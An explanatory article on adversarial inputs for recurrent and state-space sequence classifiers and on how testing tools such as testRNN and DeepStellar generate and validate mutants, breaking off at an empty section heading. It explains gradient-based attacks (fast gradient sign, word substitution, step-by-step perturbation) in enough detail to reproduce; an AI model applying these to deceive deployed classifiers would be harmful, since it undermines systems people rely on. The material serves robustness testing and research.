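# Imperceptible adversarial inputs for testing recurrent sequence classifiers, and how they are validated

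## Recurrent classifiers and the problem of testing them

A recurrent neural network handles sequences, such as the words of a sentence, the samples of a sound wave or the readings of a heart monitor. It processes one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. A recurrent classifier turns those states into a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A small change to the input sometimes flips the label. Since about 2016 researchers have built methods that search for such changes, both to study attacks and to find defects before users do.

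If modifying an input changes the label a classifier predicts, the change is a defect only if the original label is still correct. Nobody has labelled the modified input, so a testing tool has no known correct label to compare with the prediction.

### How the network carries memory forward

A feedforward network, the ordinary kind, handles each input by itself: its output for the fifth word of a sentence is the same whatever the first four were. A recurrent network computes each new hidden state from the current element and the previous hidden state. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the simplest version for one of their experiments:

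hₜ = tanh(W_in · xₜ + W · hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the element at step t, training sets the weights W_in and W and the offset b, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can process sequences of any length. Unfolding the network, which means writing out its steps in order, turns the loop into a chain of calculations through which one can compute gradients.

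Plain recurrent networks train badly on long sequences because the training signal from early steps tends to shrink towards zero. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from the 1990s, eases the problem with a second memory and a set of gates. The equations below are from *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which built the testing tool testRNN around them. The candidate gₜ is on its own line for readability.

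- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)
- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)
- Candidate: gₜ = tanh(W_c · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_c)
- Cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)
- Hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The function σ maps numbers to values between 0 and 1, so every gate is a vector of fractions. The cell state c is the long-term memory. The forget gate sets how much of each old entry is kept, and the input gate sets how much of the new candidate is added. The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which goes both to the next step and to the layers that produce the label.

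If one entry of the cell state is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −1, the new value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.3), or about 0.43.

The forget gate also affects how long a perturbation lasts, because each later step multiplies any shift in the cell state by the gate's value. At a value of 0.9, about a third of the shift remains after ten steps, and at 0.5, about a thousandth. These figures cover only the direct effect. The perturbation also changes the hidden state, which feeds into the later gates and can enlarge the effect. Even so, the position of a change in the sequence may matter as much as its size.

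*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that an LSTM's gates might protect it by filtering out small perturbations as noise. The paper's own LSTM is poorly suited to testing this because it receives all 30 features of a network connection in a single step, so the forget gate has no earlier memory to act on.

### One label, or an output at every step

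Some classifiers give one label for the whole sequence. The film-review classifier of Papernot and colleagues computes the label from the average of the LSTM's outputs over all the words, while the intrusion detector uses only the last hidden state. Other networks give an output at every step. The detector in *Low-Latency State Space Voice Activity Detection with Robust Onset Time Evaluation* (2026) produces a probability of speech for each short frame of audio. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) covers both cases with spoken words. Its word classifier takes a sample containing the entire word. Its keyword spotter uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a smaller variant of the LSTM) to process a continuous stream in 10-millisecond windows, with no advance information about where a word begins.

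A recurrent classifier is easier to test when it gives one label for the whole sequence, because two labels either match or differ. When it gives an output at every step, the tester has to decide how many outputs must change, and by how much, before the result counts as a failure.

A recurrent classifier that processes a stream may also keep state from earlier input. *Window Size Matters* (2026) benchmarks voice activity detectors, which decide whether anyone is speaking. Silero, a recurrent detector, did poorly at some settings. One possible reason the paper gives, but did not test, is that the benchmark script never reset Silero's state, so one recording could affect the result for the next. Even so, anyone comparing a seed with its mutant should start both runs from the same state.

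### Where recurrent networks are in use

Transformers, which process a sequence through attention rather than a step-by-step memory, are now the industry standard for language models. Recurrent networks are still used on small devices and for streaming input. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) detects when a caller is talking with the Silero model, which takes up 2 megabytes and processes 32 milliseconds of audio in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. *Multiplier-less Neural Network Inference for Low-Power Embedded LSTMs* (2026) cites LSTMs that predict blood glucose, classify heartbeats and detect emotions from body signals. *Development of an efficient deep learning model for arrhythmia detection* uses GRU and LSTM layers after convolutional ones to find irregular heart rhythms in 30-second segments of smartwatch data.

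Recurrence has also come back into large models in the form of state-space models. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the core of the earlier Mamba-2 layer as

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

The factor αₜ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, much as a forget gate does. But the layer computes αₜ from the current element alone, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state. Kimi, NVIDIA and Tencent have all built large hybrid models that combine similar recurrent layers with attention. Smaller ones are appearing in medicine, such as *AF-Mamba* (2026), which predicts the onset of atrial fibrillation. Most testing tools for recurrent networks date from 2016 to 2022, and those that measure LSTM gates would need adapting to run on these layers.

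### What counts as an adversarial input

Testers begin with a seed input, an original that the model usually classifies correctly. They apply a perturbation, and the result is a mutant. Papernot and colleagues take over a definition from earlier work on images, in which an adversarial input is the solution of a minimisation:

δ* = argmin ‖δ‖  subject to  f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The goal is to find δ*, the smallest perturbation δ that changes the output of model f on seed x. The adversarial input is then x + δ*. Finding the exact minimum is not guaranteed for deep networks, so practical methods use a perturbation that is small enough. When the output is itself a sequence, requiring only that it change is too loose, so Papernot and colleagues instead require ‖f(x + δ) − y*‖ < Δ, where y* is a target sequence chosen by the attacker and Δ is the tolerance.

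Which change is "smallest" depends on the norm used to measure its size. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image shifts by 0.01, the change has a Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares) of 0.28 and a maximum norm (the largest single change) of 0.01. Shifting only one pixel by 0.28 gives the same Euclidean norm but a maximum norm 28 times as large, and the two altered images would not look alike.

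The formula compares the model's output with its output for the original input, not with the correct label. A small norm is assumed to mean that nothing important about the input has changed. For testing, a mutant that changes the model's output counts as adversarial only if its correct output is the same as the seed's.

For images and audio, a small perturbation norm is at least a reasonable stand-in for imperceptibility. Both consist of numbers on a nearly continuous scale, so a tester can shift them by less than a person would notice. The norm is still only an approximation, because imperceptibility depends on what people notice.

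Words have no such scale. The film-review model has a dictionary of 10,000 words and represents each as 128 numbers, but a point halfway between two words is generally not a word. A tester can count the changed words, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), a separate team from the one behind testRNN, point out in *AEON* that every change to a text is perceptible. In one of their examples, a mutation tool replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged". The two words are synonyms only in the legal sense, so the replacement changed the question's meaning.

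So a tester working with text has to aim for something other than invisibility. One candidate is validity, meaning the mutant is still a recognisable input of the kind the model was built for. The other is label preservation, meaning the seed's label is still correct for the mutant. A mutant can be valid without preserving the label.

### The testing loop

An attacker needs one adversarial input. A tester wants a suite, a growing collection of inputs that exercises the model in many different ways. In testRNN, and in outline in many similar tools, the work runs in a loop:

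1. Pick an input from the suite, which at first holds only seeds.
2. Mutate it, for instance by adding noise to an image or swapping a word.
3. Run the model on the mutant.
4. Apply the test oracle, the rule that decides whether the output is right or wrong.
5. Add the mutant to the suite. If it failed, also put it on a separate list of adversarial inputs.

The loop stops when coverage, the share of a defined set of internal behaviours that the test suite has triggered, is high enough. Mutants go back into the pool, so small changes can accumulate. testRNN therefore records which seed each mutant descends from and measures the mutant's distance from that seed.

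The published algorithm compares a mutant's output with that of its immediate parent, but the accompanying text describes a comparison with the output of the known sample. If the parent was already misclassified, a correctly classified child would count as a failure under the published algorithm.

Huang and colleagues distinguish testing to find defects from testing to estimate how reliable a system will be in daily use, and put their loop in the first group. The adversary rate, the share of generated test cases that count as adversarial, therefore does not estimate how often the model will fail in use.

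### The oracle problem

Step 4 is the hard one, and it is a long-standing problem in software testing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to 1978. It defines an ideal "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer but is unavailable in all but trivial cases. According to the paper, a person is the last source of information when specifications and other automatic aids are unavailable.

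Classifiers are hard to test because checking a prediction requires knowing the correct label. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) write O(x) for the correct label of x and say that a test fails when the model's prediction differs from O(x). If a program could compute O for every input, nobody would need to train the model, and asking people to label each mutant costs too much. Testers instead keep each mutant close to a labelled seed and assume that O(mutant) = O(seed).

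An example from the *AEON* study shows the assumption failing. The seed "I do not like the movie" has the label "negative". A mutation deletes "not", and the model correctly classifies "I do like the movie" as positive. The oracle compares this result with the seed's label, finds a mismatch and records a defect that does not exist. Huang and colleagues call this a false alarm. When they had people judge the output of four text-mutation methods, 44% of the test cases were false alarms.

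A wrong inherited label can also make a test pass when the model is wrong, a problem that gets less attention. Suppose the model ignores "not" and labels both sentences negative. Its output on the mutant is wrong but matches the inherited label, so the test passes. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour and sound if it accepts only correct behaviour. The wrong label breaks completeness in the earlier case and soundness in this one.

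How often this happens depends on the task as well as the mutation. A table in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) lists negating a positive clause as changing a sentiment label but not a topic label. Length probably matters too, because losing one "not" reverses the sentiment of a six-word review but may not change that of a review several hundred words long.

### Four ways to check a mutant

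The simplest check is a distance limit, under which the tester accepts a mutant only if it lies within some radius of the seed. The testRNN paper describes its radius as one within which a person cannot tell inputs apart, but only an experiment with people could confirm this. Dunn and colleagues object that a tight limit confines testing to one sort of fault, sensitivity to tiny changes, so it misses models that go wrong when an object moves or changes colour.

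A second approach is to choose mutations that should preserve meaning. Some domains guarantee this. For example, one of testRNN's test models takes molecules written as strings of symbols. Chemists can write the same molecule as many strings, so replacing one of these strings with another cannot change the correct answer.

To mutate film reviews, testRNN borrows four operations from *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019): replacing words with synonyms, inserting words, swapping words and deleting words at random. None of these is guaranteed to preserve a review's meaning. Random deletion removes each word with a fixed probability, and at 0.1, a value Wei and Zou recommend, a lone "not" disappears from about one mutant in ten. Wei and Zou designed the operations to enlarge training sets, where a few wrong labels among thousands may do little harm, but in a test suite each wrong label can become a false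 bug report.

Wei and Zou checked whether altered sentences keep their labels. They trained a recurrent network, fed it original sentences with nine altered versions of each, and plotted its internal outputs in two dimensions. The altered versions clustered around their originals, so Wei and Zou concluded, without using human readers, that the labels mostly held. This evidence is nearly circular for testing purposes, because a network that ignores "not" would also place the two film reviews side by side.

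An automatic validator is a separate program that scores each mutant. The one in *AEON* compares the few words around each edit as well as the whole sentence, because a single changed word has little effect on an average over a long sentence. It also uses a language model to estimate how natural the wording is. Its scores for meaning reached an area under the curve of 0.742. This means that, given one mutant that people judged to have changed meaning and one that they judged had not, the validator ranks the pair correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That is good enough to decide which mutants a person should look at first, but rather weak for deciding on its own whether a mutant is valid.

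That leaves human judgement, which is slow and expensive, and which the other three checks are meant to approximate. In earlier experiments by Dunn and colleagues, people agreed that about 80% of generated test images kept the seed's label. Dunn and colleagues consider this high enough to reveal faults, which is true if someone then inspects the failures. But roughly one expected label in five would be wrong, so a failure rate based on these tests would be unreliable.

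Validation also depends heavily on what people are asked to judge. They can say whether they notice a difference, whether the input looks normal, or which label it should have, and an input can pass one of these tests and fail another. A reader will notice an odd synonym in a review and still give the review the same label. The same reader may miss that a "not" has been removed from a long paragraph, so the change goes unnoticed even though the original label is now wrong.

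## Papernot and colleagues: changing words in film reviews by following the gradient

A tester who mutates inputs at random may need many tries to find one that changes the label. With access to the network's weights, the tester can instead calculate how strongly each element of the input affects the output, then change the input in the direction that moves the output furthest from the original label. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 how to do this for recurrent networks. Researchers already did it routinely for feedforward networks, but recurrent networks were harder because the chain rule works along a chain of operations with a start and an end, and a hidden state that feeds back into itself forms a cycle.

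### Unfolding and the Jacobian

Unfolding removes the cycle. For a sequence of three elements, the plain network becomes

h₃ = tanh(W_in x₃ + b + W tanh(W_in x₂ + b + W tanh(W_in x₁ + b + W h₀)))

These are three nested copies of one function, so the chain rule applies. The derivative of tanh(a) is 1 − tanh²(a). If Dₜ is the diagonal matrix with the values 1 − hₜ² on its diagonal, then

∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ = Dₜ W  and  ∂hₜ/∂xₜ = Dₜ W_in

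Suppose the network also gives an output yⱼ = W_out hⱼ + b_y at each step. Multiplying the derivatives along the path from input step i to output step j gives

∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = W_out · (Dⱼ W)(Dⱼ₋₁ W) ⋯ (Dᵢ₊₁ W) · Dᵢ W_in

The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives. Its entry for i and j is the rate at which the output at step j changes with the input at step i. The entry is zero if i comes after j, because the network has not yet processed that input. Each extra step between input and output adds another factor of D W, so the recurrent weights W largely determine whether the effect of an early change fades or grows.

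### The fast gradient sign method

For continuous inputs, the simplest way to use these derivatives is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015:

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓ c(f, x, y))

Here c is the cost that training tries to reduce by adjusting the weights. It is high when the output of model f on input x is far from the label y. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the cost. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every input element with a non-zero derivative moves by exactly ε. If the cost were linear, no other perturbation with a maximum norm of ε would raise it more.

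A network with a single hidden number is small enough to check by hand. Let hₜ = tanh(0.9 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with h₀ = 0. The class is positive if h₃ is above zero and negative if it is below.

| Step | Input | State | ∂h₃/∂xₜ | Input lowered by 0.01 | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0997 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.0898 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.0397 | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.0057 | 1.00 | −0.04 | −0.0213 |

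The final state is about +0.006, so the class is positive. All three derivatives are positive, so the attack should lower every input. Lowering each by 0.01 should reduce the state by 0.01 × (0.80 + 0.90 + 1.00) = 0.027. The state does fall by 0.027, to about −0.021, and the class becomes negative.

A shift of 0.0022 at each step would have been enough, because small shifts add up along the sequence. A change to the last input alone would need to be about 0.0057. In a long sequence the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … approaches 10, so shifting every input by 0.01 can move the final state by nearly 0.1. With a recurrent weight above 1, the sum would grow without limit, but the flattening of tanh would limit the change in the final state.

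When a network gives an output at every step, the Jacobian can also be used to change one output while mostly leaving the others alone, by picking an input step whose derivative is large for that output and small for the rest. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a small network trained on artificial sequences, where certain outputs depended on the input one or two steps earlier. To alter the outputs at steps 5 and 8, they made large changes only at input steps 4 and 6, which matches those delays. They showed one example and left a quantitative evaluation for later.

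### From a direction to a word

In the film-review classifier, the gradient gives a direction in which to move a word's embedding, the 128 numbers that represent it. A slightly shifted embedding generally matches no word, so the 2016 algorithm looks for a dictionary word that lies in roughly the right direction:

1. Classify the review and note the label.
2. Pick a word in the review. The algorithm does not specify which.
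3. Calculate how the score for the current label changes with each of the word's 128 numbers, and keep only the signs.
4. For every word in the dictionary, subtract its embedding from that of the current word and take the signs of the differences. Choose the word whose signs best match those from step 3.
5. Make the replacement. If the label has not changed, return to step 2.

Because of the order of subtraction, the replacement lies in the direction that lowers the current label's score. With only two labels, this also raises the probability of the other label.

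Step 4 is the weak point because it compares directions and ignores distance. Suppose embeddings had three numbers, the current word's embedding were (0.2, −0.1, 0.5) and the signs from step 3 were (+, −, +). The algorithm would score the candidates (0.1, 0, 0.4) and (−3, 4, −2) equally, as perfect matches, even though the first is much closer to the original and so more likely to have a similar meaning.

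### What the 100% figure means

Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM on a little over 2,000 reviews and tested it on about 500 others. It classified all the training reviews correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, a sign that it had partly memorised its training set. They then ran the algorithm on 2,000 training reviews, which averaged 71.06 words. It made the LSTM misclassify every review, changing an average of 9.18 words in each, or about one word in eight.

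The 100% error rate was measured on training data. The paper gives no error rate for unseen reviews, and that rate is hard to guess. The network may be more confident about reviews it has memorised, in which case unseen reviews would need fewer word changes to be misclassified.

The 100% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm stops only when the label flips and could in principle replace every word in a review. The average of 9.18 replacements is more informative, though some reviews may have flipped after one change and others after thirty.

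In the paper's example, the seed is a negative review that begins "I wouldn't rent this one". The algorithm replaced "I" with "Excellent", giving "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and the network classified the result as positive. Any reader would notice this change, so the mutant is not imperceptible. Its validity is also doubtful, since the sentence is no longer grammatical. But a reader would still take the review as negative, so the mutant preserves the label. The network's classification is therefore wrong, and a tester could fairly report a defect.

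That conclusion may not carry over to the other 1,999 reviews. Papernot and colleagues observe that the algorithm inserts words with highly positive connotations. One such word barely changes the meaning of a negative review, but nine might leave a reader unsure what the reviewer thought, and the classifier's changed answer could then be reasonable rather than a failure. The experiment included no human readers, and the paper leaves grammar and indistinguishability to future work. Later methods restrict replacements to words of similar meaning.

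The experiment also did not produce a test suite in the sense of the testing loop. Papernot and colleagues ran the algorithm on each review until its classification flipped, and did not measure whether two failures exercised the network in different ways.

### Perturbing one step at a time

An attacker who unfolds the network needs the whole sequence before computing the first change. This works for a stored review, but not for altering a live signal, such as speech, as it arrives. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this limitation by treating the network as a dynamical system, with the hidden state as the system's state and the perturbation as the control input that steers it.

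They choose a function V(h) that is low when the hidden state is well inside the region for the correct class and rises as the state leaves it. At each step the perturbation is

d = α · sgn(∇ₓf(h, x)ᵀ ∇ₕV(h))

where f is the network's one-step update, h is the current state of the perturbed run and α sets the size. This is essentially a fast gradient sign step for a single update. It uses the current input and state and nothing from the future, so the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Earlier perturbations still count, because they have already moved h.

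The step-by-step rule doesn't account for how changing one state affects later ones. In the worked example it gives the same answer as the full gradient, because pushing the state down early also pushes it down at the end. If the recurrent weight were −0.9 instead of 0.9, a lower second state would raise the third. The full gradient would then raise the second input and lower the other two. The step-by-step rule would lower all three and move the final state only about a third as far. It is unclear how often this matters in trained networks. Deka and colleagues compared their rule with a perturbation optimised over a whole sequence, using one sine wave that a network had to classify by frequency. The two perturbations changed sign at about the same points, and both fooled the network.

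They also prove conditions under which a perturbation is guaranteed to drive the network's state away from its normal path. Imagine two copies of the network, one reading the clean input and the other the perturbed input. The proof requires that any gap between their hidden states would keep widening even if the perturbation stopped, and that a change in the input can always push the states further apart. For a single tanh unit, in the continuous-time approximation the paper uses, the requirement that the gap keep widening becomes

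U > cosh²(U h + w x + b)

where U is the unit's weight on its own previous state and w its weight on the input. Since cosh² is never below 1, U must be greater than 1. The worked example has a weight of 0.9 and fails the condition, yet a tiny perturbation flipped its class. So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also very demanding: no tanh unit satisfies it over the full range of states from −1 to 1, because the right-hand side exceeds U when the unit is near saturation. And a widening gap between states does not guarantee a different label. For a tester, the theorem is probably less useful than the attack.

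The attack works well on continuous inputs. A plain recurrent network that processed images of handwritten digits row by row classified 96% of them correctly. When Deka and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05, accuracy fell to 61%, and at 0.1 to 30%. Another network used motion sensors to recognise what a person was doing. The attack changed the label of every sitting or standing signal it was tried on, but only 21% of those for lying down. It is unclear what "imperceptible" should mean for these signals, since few people could tell sitting from standing by looking at the nine unaltered sensor curves.

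For film reviews, Deka and colleagues tried to fix the problem of "Excellent". They use the language model GPT-2 to propose words that could follow the previous four, and filter them with the help of a grammar tagger. From the 20 most relevant, they choose the word closest to the original that lies on the correct side of the gradient. In one negative review, "this film is really bad" became "this film is really fantastic", and the network switched to positive with 98% confidence. The reviewer still calls the story poor and the film garbage, so the correct label remains negative.

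Their other example is less convincing. After the changes, a positive review contained the phrases "extremely flawed" and "double terrible moments", and a reader could reasonably call the result negative. The wording is also often garbled, perhaps because GPT-2 is given the four preceding words of the original review and not the replacements already made. Deka and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences make no sense. They report no success rate for reviews and no judgements by readers.

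### Gradient attacks on state-space models

In the simplest state-space layers, such as S4, the matrices A, B and C are fixed after training. The layer computes hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ and yₜ = C hₜ, so the derivative of output j with respect to an earlier input i is C Aʲ⁻ⁱ B. Because there is no tanh, this derivative is the same for every input sequence. In Mamba, B, C and a step size Δ depend on the current element, so perturbing an element also changes the parameters used to process it.

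Neither design offers much protection by itself. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, trained five kinds of state-space model to classify small colour photographs as sequences of 1,024 pixels. They attacked the models with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds a limit. With a limit of about 3% of the pixel range, the attack reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained Mamba from 72% to 0.5% and that of S4 from 79% to zero.

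Their results on handwritten digits show that testing with a single attack can be misleading. After training on examples made by projected gradient descent, S4 classified 99.9% of digits correctly under that same attack, but only 53% of clean digits and 0.3% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The network had adapted to one kind of perturbation. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, which a person would easily see.

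Qi and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error in fixed-parameter layers. It rises with sequence length when the perturbation pushes in one direction on average, much as the three small shifts added up in the worked example. For Mamba they predict that errors can explode, because the formula

B̄ = (exp(ΔA) − I)(ΔA)⁻¹ ΔB

contains an inverse that grows without limit as Δ approaches zero. This argument does not hold up. The first factor shrinks at the same rate and cancels the growth: with A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.001, B̄ is about 0.001. Their measurements are better evidence. After one form of adversarial training, the difference between clean and perturbed signals grew more than fortyfold across Mamba's state-space layers, far more than in the other models.

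A gradient attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, attacked VMamba, an image version of Mamba, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value. The base-size model kept 33.8% accuracy, compared with 21.6% for Swin, a transformer of similar size. When they repeated the attack without the part of the gradient that passes through Δ, VMamba's accuracy dropped to 23.2%. Only the attack had changed, so much of the apparent advantage over Swin may come from gradients that misdirect the attack, although Du and colleagues interpret the result as a defensive property of Δ.

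Blocking the gradient through A made no difference, which they attribute to A being hard for the attack to estimate. A simpler explanation is that A does not depend on the input, so no input gradient passes through it.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, also found that small Mamba-based models resist attacks better than Swin, but that larger ones lose this advantage. The models were robust to smooth perturbations, even strong ones, but their performance dropped quickly when the perturbation varied finely from pixel to pixel. A distance limit alone would not distinguish between these two kinds of perturbation.

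The Jacobian can also serve as a defence. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate an upper bound on each derivative of an LSTM or S4 cell and penalise large bounds during training. Synonym attacks cut an ordinary LSTM's accuracy on film reviews from 89.1% to below 2%, whereas the penalised version kept at least 76.8%. S4 improved less, keeping between 43% and 53%, and Bouri and Saoud leave Mamba for future work. The attacks search through synonyms instead of following gradients. Bouri and Saoud describe their best figure, 84.3%, as certified robust accuracy, but it matches the accuracy that remained after one particular search attack, so a better search could lower it.

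All these studies limit the size of the perturbation or the choice of words. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, instead let the perturbation grow until an automatic detector would raise an alarm. Their model forecasts time series such as electricity use rather than classifying them, but the mathematics is closely related. Their bound on the worst-case error can grow exponentially with input length if the recurrent matrix has an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1, which is the many-dimensional version of a recurrent weight above 1.

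They also tried an attack without gradients that rescales the recent readings as far as possible without triggering the detector. On data about births in the United States, projected gradient descent barely changed the average error, from 379.1 to 379.5, while rescaling raised it to 922.4. Because the attack was designed to avoid triggering the detector, its success in doing so doesn't show that people would miss the change. Someone looking at a chart of the readings might well notice that the whole curve had shifted.

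## DeepStellar: generating tests from a model of the hidden states

Gradient attacks find failures one seed at a time and don't show whether a new failure exercises the network differently from earlier ones. In ordinary software, testers judge the variety of a test suite by counting the lines or branches of code it runs. A neural network runs much the same code on every input, so researchers count its internal behaviours instead.

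Testers of feedforward networks usually measure coverage by neuron, and a suite covers a neuron if at least one input activates it strongly. A tester can unfold a recurrent network and do the same, but a long recording then produces more layers than a short one, and no layer has a fixed role. *Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) proposed counting covered regions of the space of hidden states instead, and tested a speech recogniser with a tool called DeepCruiser. (This is not the team that attacked VMamba.) *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) simplified the method, generated tests for networks that classify handwritten digits, and added a detector for adversarial inputs.

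### From hidden states to a Markov chain

DeepStellar builds its model of a trained network in four steps:

1. **Record.** Run the network on its training data and save the hidden state after every step. The series of states for one input is its trace.
2. **Reduce.** Apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the saved states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. Keep the first k directions.
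3. **Divide.** On each of the k dimensions, cut the range between the lowest and highest recorded values into m equal intervals. This gives a grid of mᵏ cells, and all hidden states that fall in one cell count as the same abstract state.
4. **Count.** For every pair of cells, count how often a training trace moves from one to the other in a single step.

The counts become probabilities:

Pr(a → b) = (steps from cell a to cell b) / (all steps that start in cell a)

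The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The network itself does not behave this way, because its next hidden state depends on the next input and on the exact values of the current state. The chain is better understood as a summary of how often the training data moves the network from one state to another. DeepCruiser used a more detailed model, a Markov decision process, which keeps separate probabilities for different regions of the input. DeepStellar drops the inputs, and Du, Xie and colleagues list restoring them as future work in *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a short companion paper about the tool.

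The chain depends heavily on the choice of k and m. The digit LSTM has a hidden state of 128 numbers. With k = 3 and m = 10 there are 1,000 cells, and the training images visit 632 of them and make 6,186 different moves between them. With k = 6 and m = 40 there are about 4.1 billion cells. The same images visit 194,765 of these but make only 213,978 different moves, or 1.1 per visited cell, so the chain is close to a list of individual training traces.

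The coarse grid has the opposite weakness, because two hidden states that lead to different labels could easily share a cell. Principal component analysis reduces the states from 128 dimensions to three by keeping the directions in which they vary most, and these may not be the directions that decide the label. Du and colleagues do not report how much of the variation the three dimensions retain.

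### State, boundary and transition coverage

A small example shows how the coverage measures work. Suppose only one number remains after the reduction, and the tester cuts its training range, from −0.5 to 0.5, into five cells numbered 1 to 5. Four training inputs produce these traces:

- 3 → 2 → 1
- 3 → 3 → 5
- 3 → 2 → 3
- 3 → 5 → 5

The training data visit cells 1, 2, 3 and 5 but never cell 4, and make six different moves. Of the five steps that start in cell 3, two go to cell 2, two go to cell 5 and one stays in cell 3, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

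Now take a test suite of two inputs, with the traces 3 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 4 → 5.

- **Basic state coverage** is the share of the cells visited in training that the suite also visits. The suite visits cells 2, 3 and 5 out of four, so coverage is 75%.
- **Basic transition coverage** is the same share for moves. The suite repeats 3 → 2 and 2 → 3 out of six, so coverage is 33%.
- **n-step boundary coverage** concerns cells that training never visited. It is the share of those within n cells of a visited one that the suite reaches. For n = 1 they are cell 4 and the two cells just beyond the ends of the range. The suite reaches cell 4, so coverage is again 33%.

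With several dimensions, the distance between two cells is the sum of the differences in their positions along each dimension.

When the second test input passes through cell 4, the network does something it never did in training, but this adds nothing to basic state or transition coverage. A tool that maximises either measure therefore looks for inputs that cover more of the states or transitions seen in training. Du and colleagues argue that a good test suite should cover cells both inside and outside the region visited in training, but they used only the two basic measures to guide test generation. Cells outside that region were hard to reach, and no strategy covered more than 2% of those within three steps of it.

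DeepStellar also defines weighted versions of its coverage measures, in which a cell counts for more if the training data visit it often. On the digit LSTM, 100 ordinary test images visit 54.59% of the familiar cells, but these cells contain 96.44% of all the hidden states recorded in training. The cells that coverage guidance adds after that are mostly ones the training data rarely visit. The reverse weighting, which favours rarely used transitions, adds very little, since its values stay within one percentage point of basic transition coverage in the paper's results.

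Rare states may not be where the defects are. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, still call the link between coverage and errors an "underlying assumption". One of DeepStellar's experiments gives some reason for caution. On a speech recogniser with the 3-by-10 grid, 100 clean recordings covered 67.9% of the cells. Adding 1,100 adversarial recordings raised this to 74.1%, while adding 1,100 mildly perturbed ones instead raised it to 74.5%. The adversarial recordings increased coverage more than the perturbed ones only when the experiment measured transition coverage or used a finer grid.

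### The generation loop

The loop starts with a queue that contains only seeds.

1. Pick an input from the queue.
2. Pick a transformation and its strength at random, and make a batch of mutants.
3. Run the network on each mutant and record its trace.
4. If the output is wrong, store the mutant in a list of failures.
5. If the output is right and the mutant reaches a cell (or makes a move) that nothing in the queue has reached yet, add it to the queue.
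6. Discard the other mutants and start again, until the time runs out.

The suite grows through step 5. If the network still classifies a rotated 7 as 7, and the image takes the hidden state somewhere no earlier test did, it becomes a new starting point that the tool can brighten or shift further. The mutations are random, but coverage determines which mutants are kept for further mutation. The tool needs access to the hidden states but doesn't use gradients.

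Unlike testRNN, DeepStellar keeps failures out of the queue, so no child descends from an input the network has already misclassified. This removes one source of wrong verdicts, but the main source remains because "right" in steps 4 and 5 means only that the output matches the seed's label.

The tool might rotate an image of a 6 a little further in each generation. As long as the network classifies the mutants as 6, they pass, and some join the queue. Once the image has rotated so far that a person would call it a 9, the tool records a pass if the network still outputs 6, which is now wrong, and a failure if it outputs 9, which is now right. The published algorithm does not limit how many transformations can build up in this way, so any limit has to come from the rules for making mutants.

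### Six hours from a hundred digits

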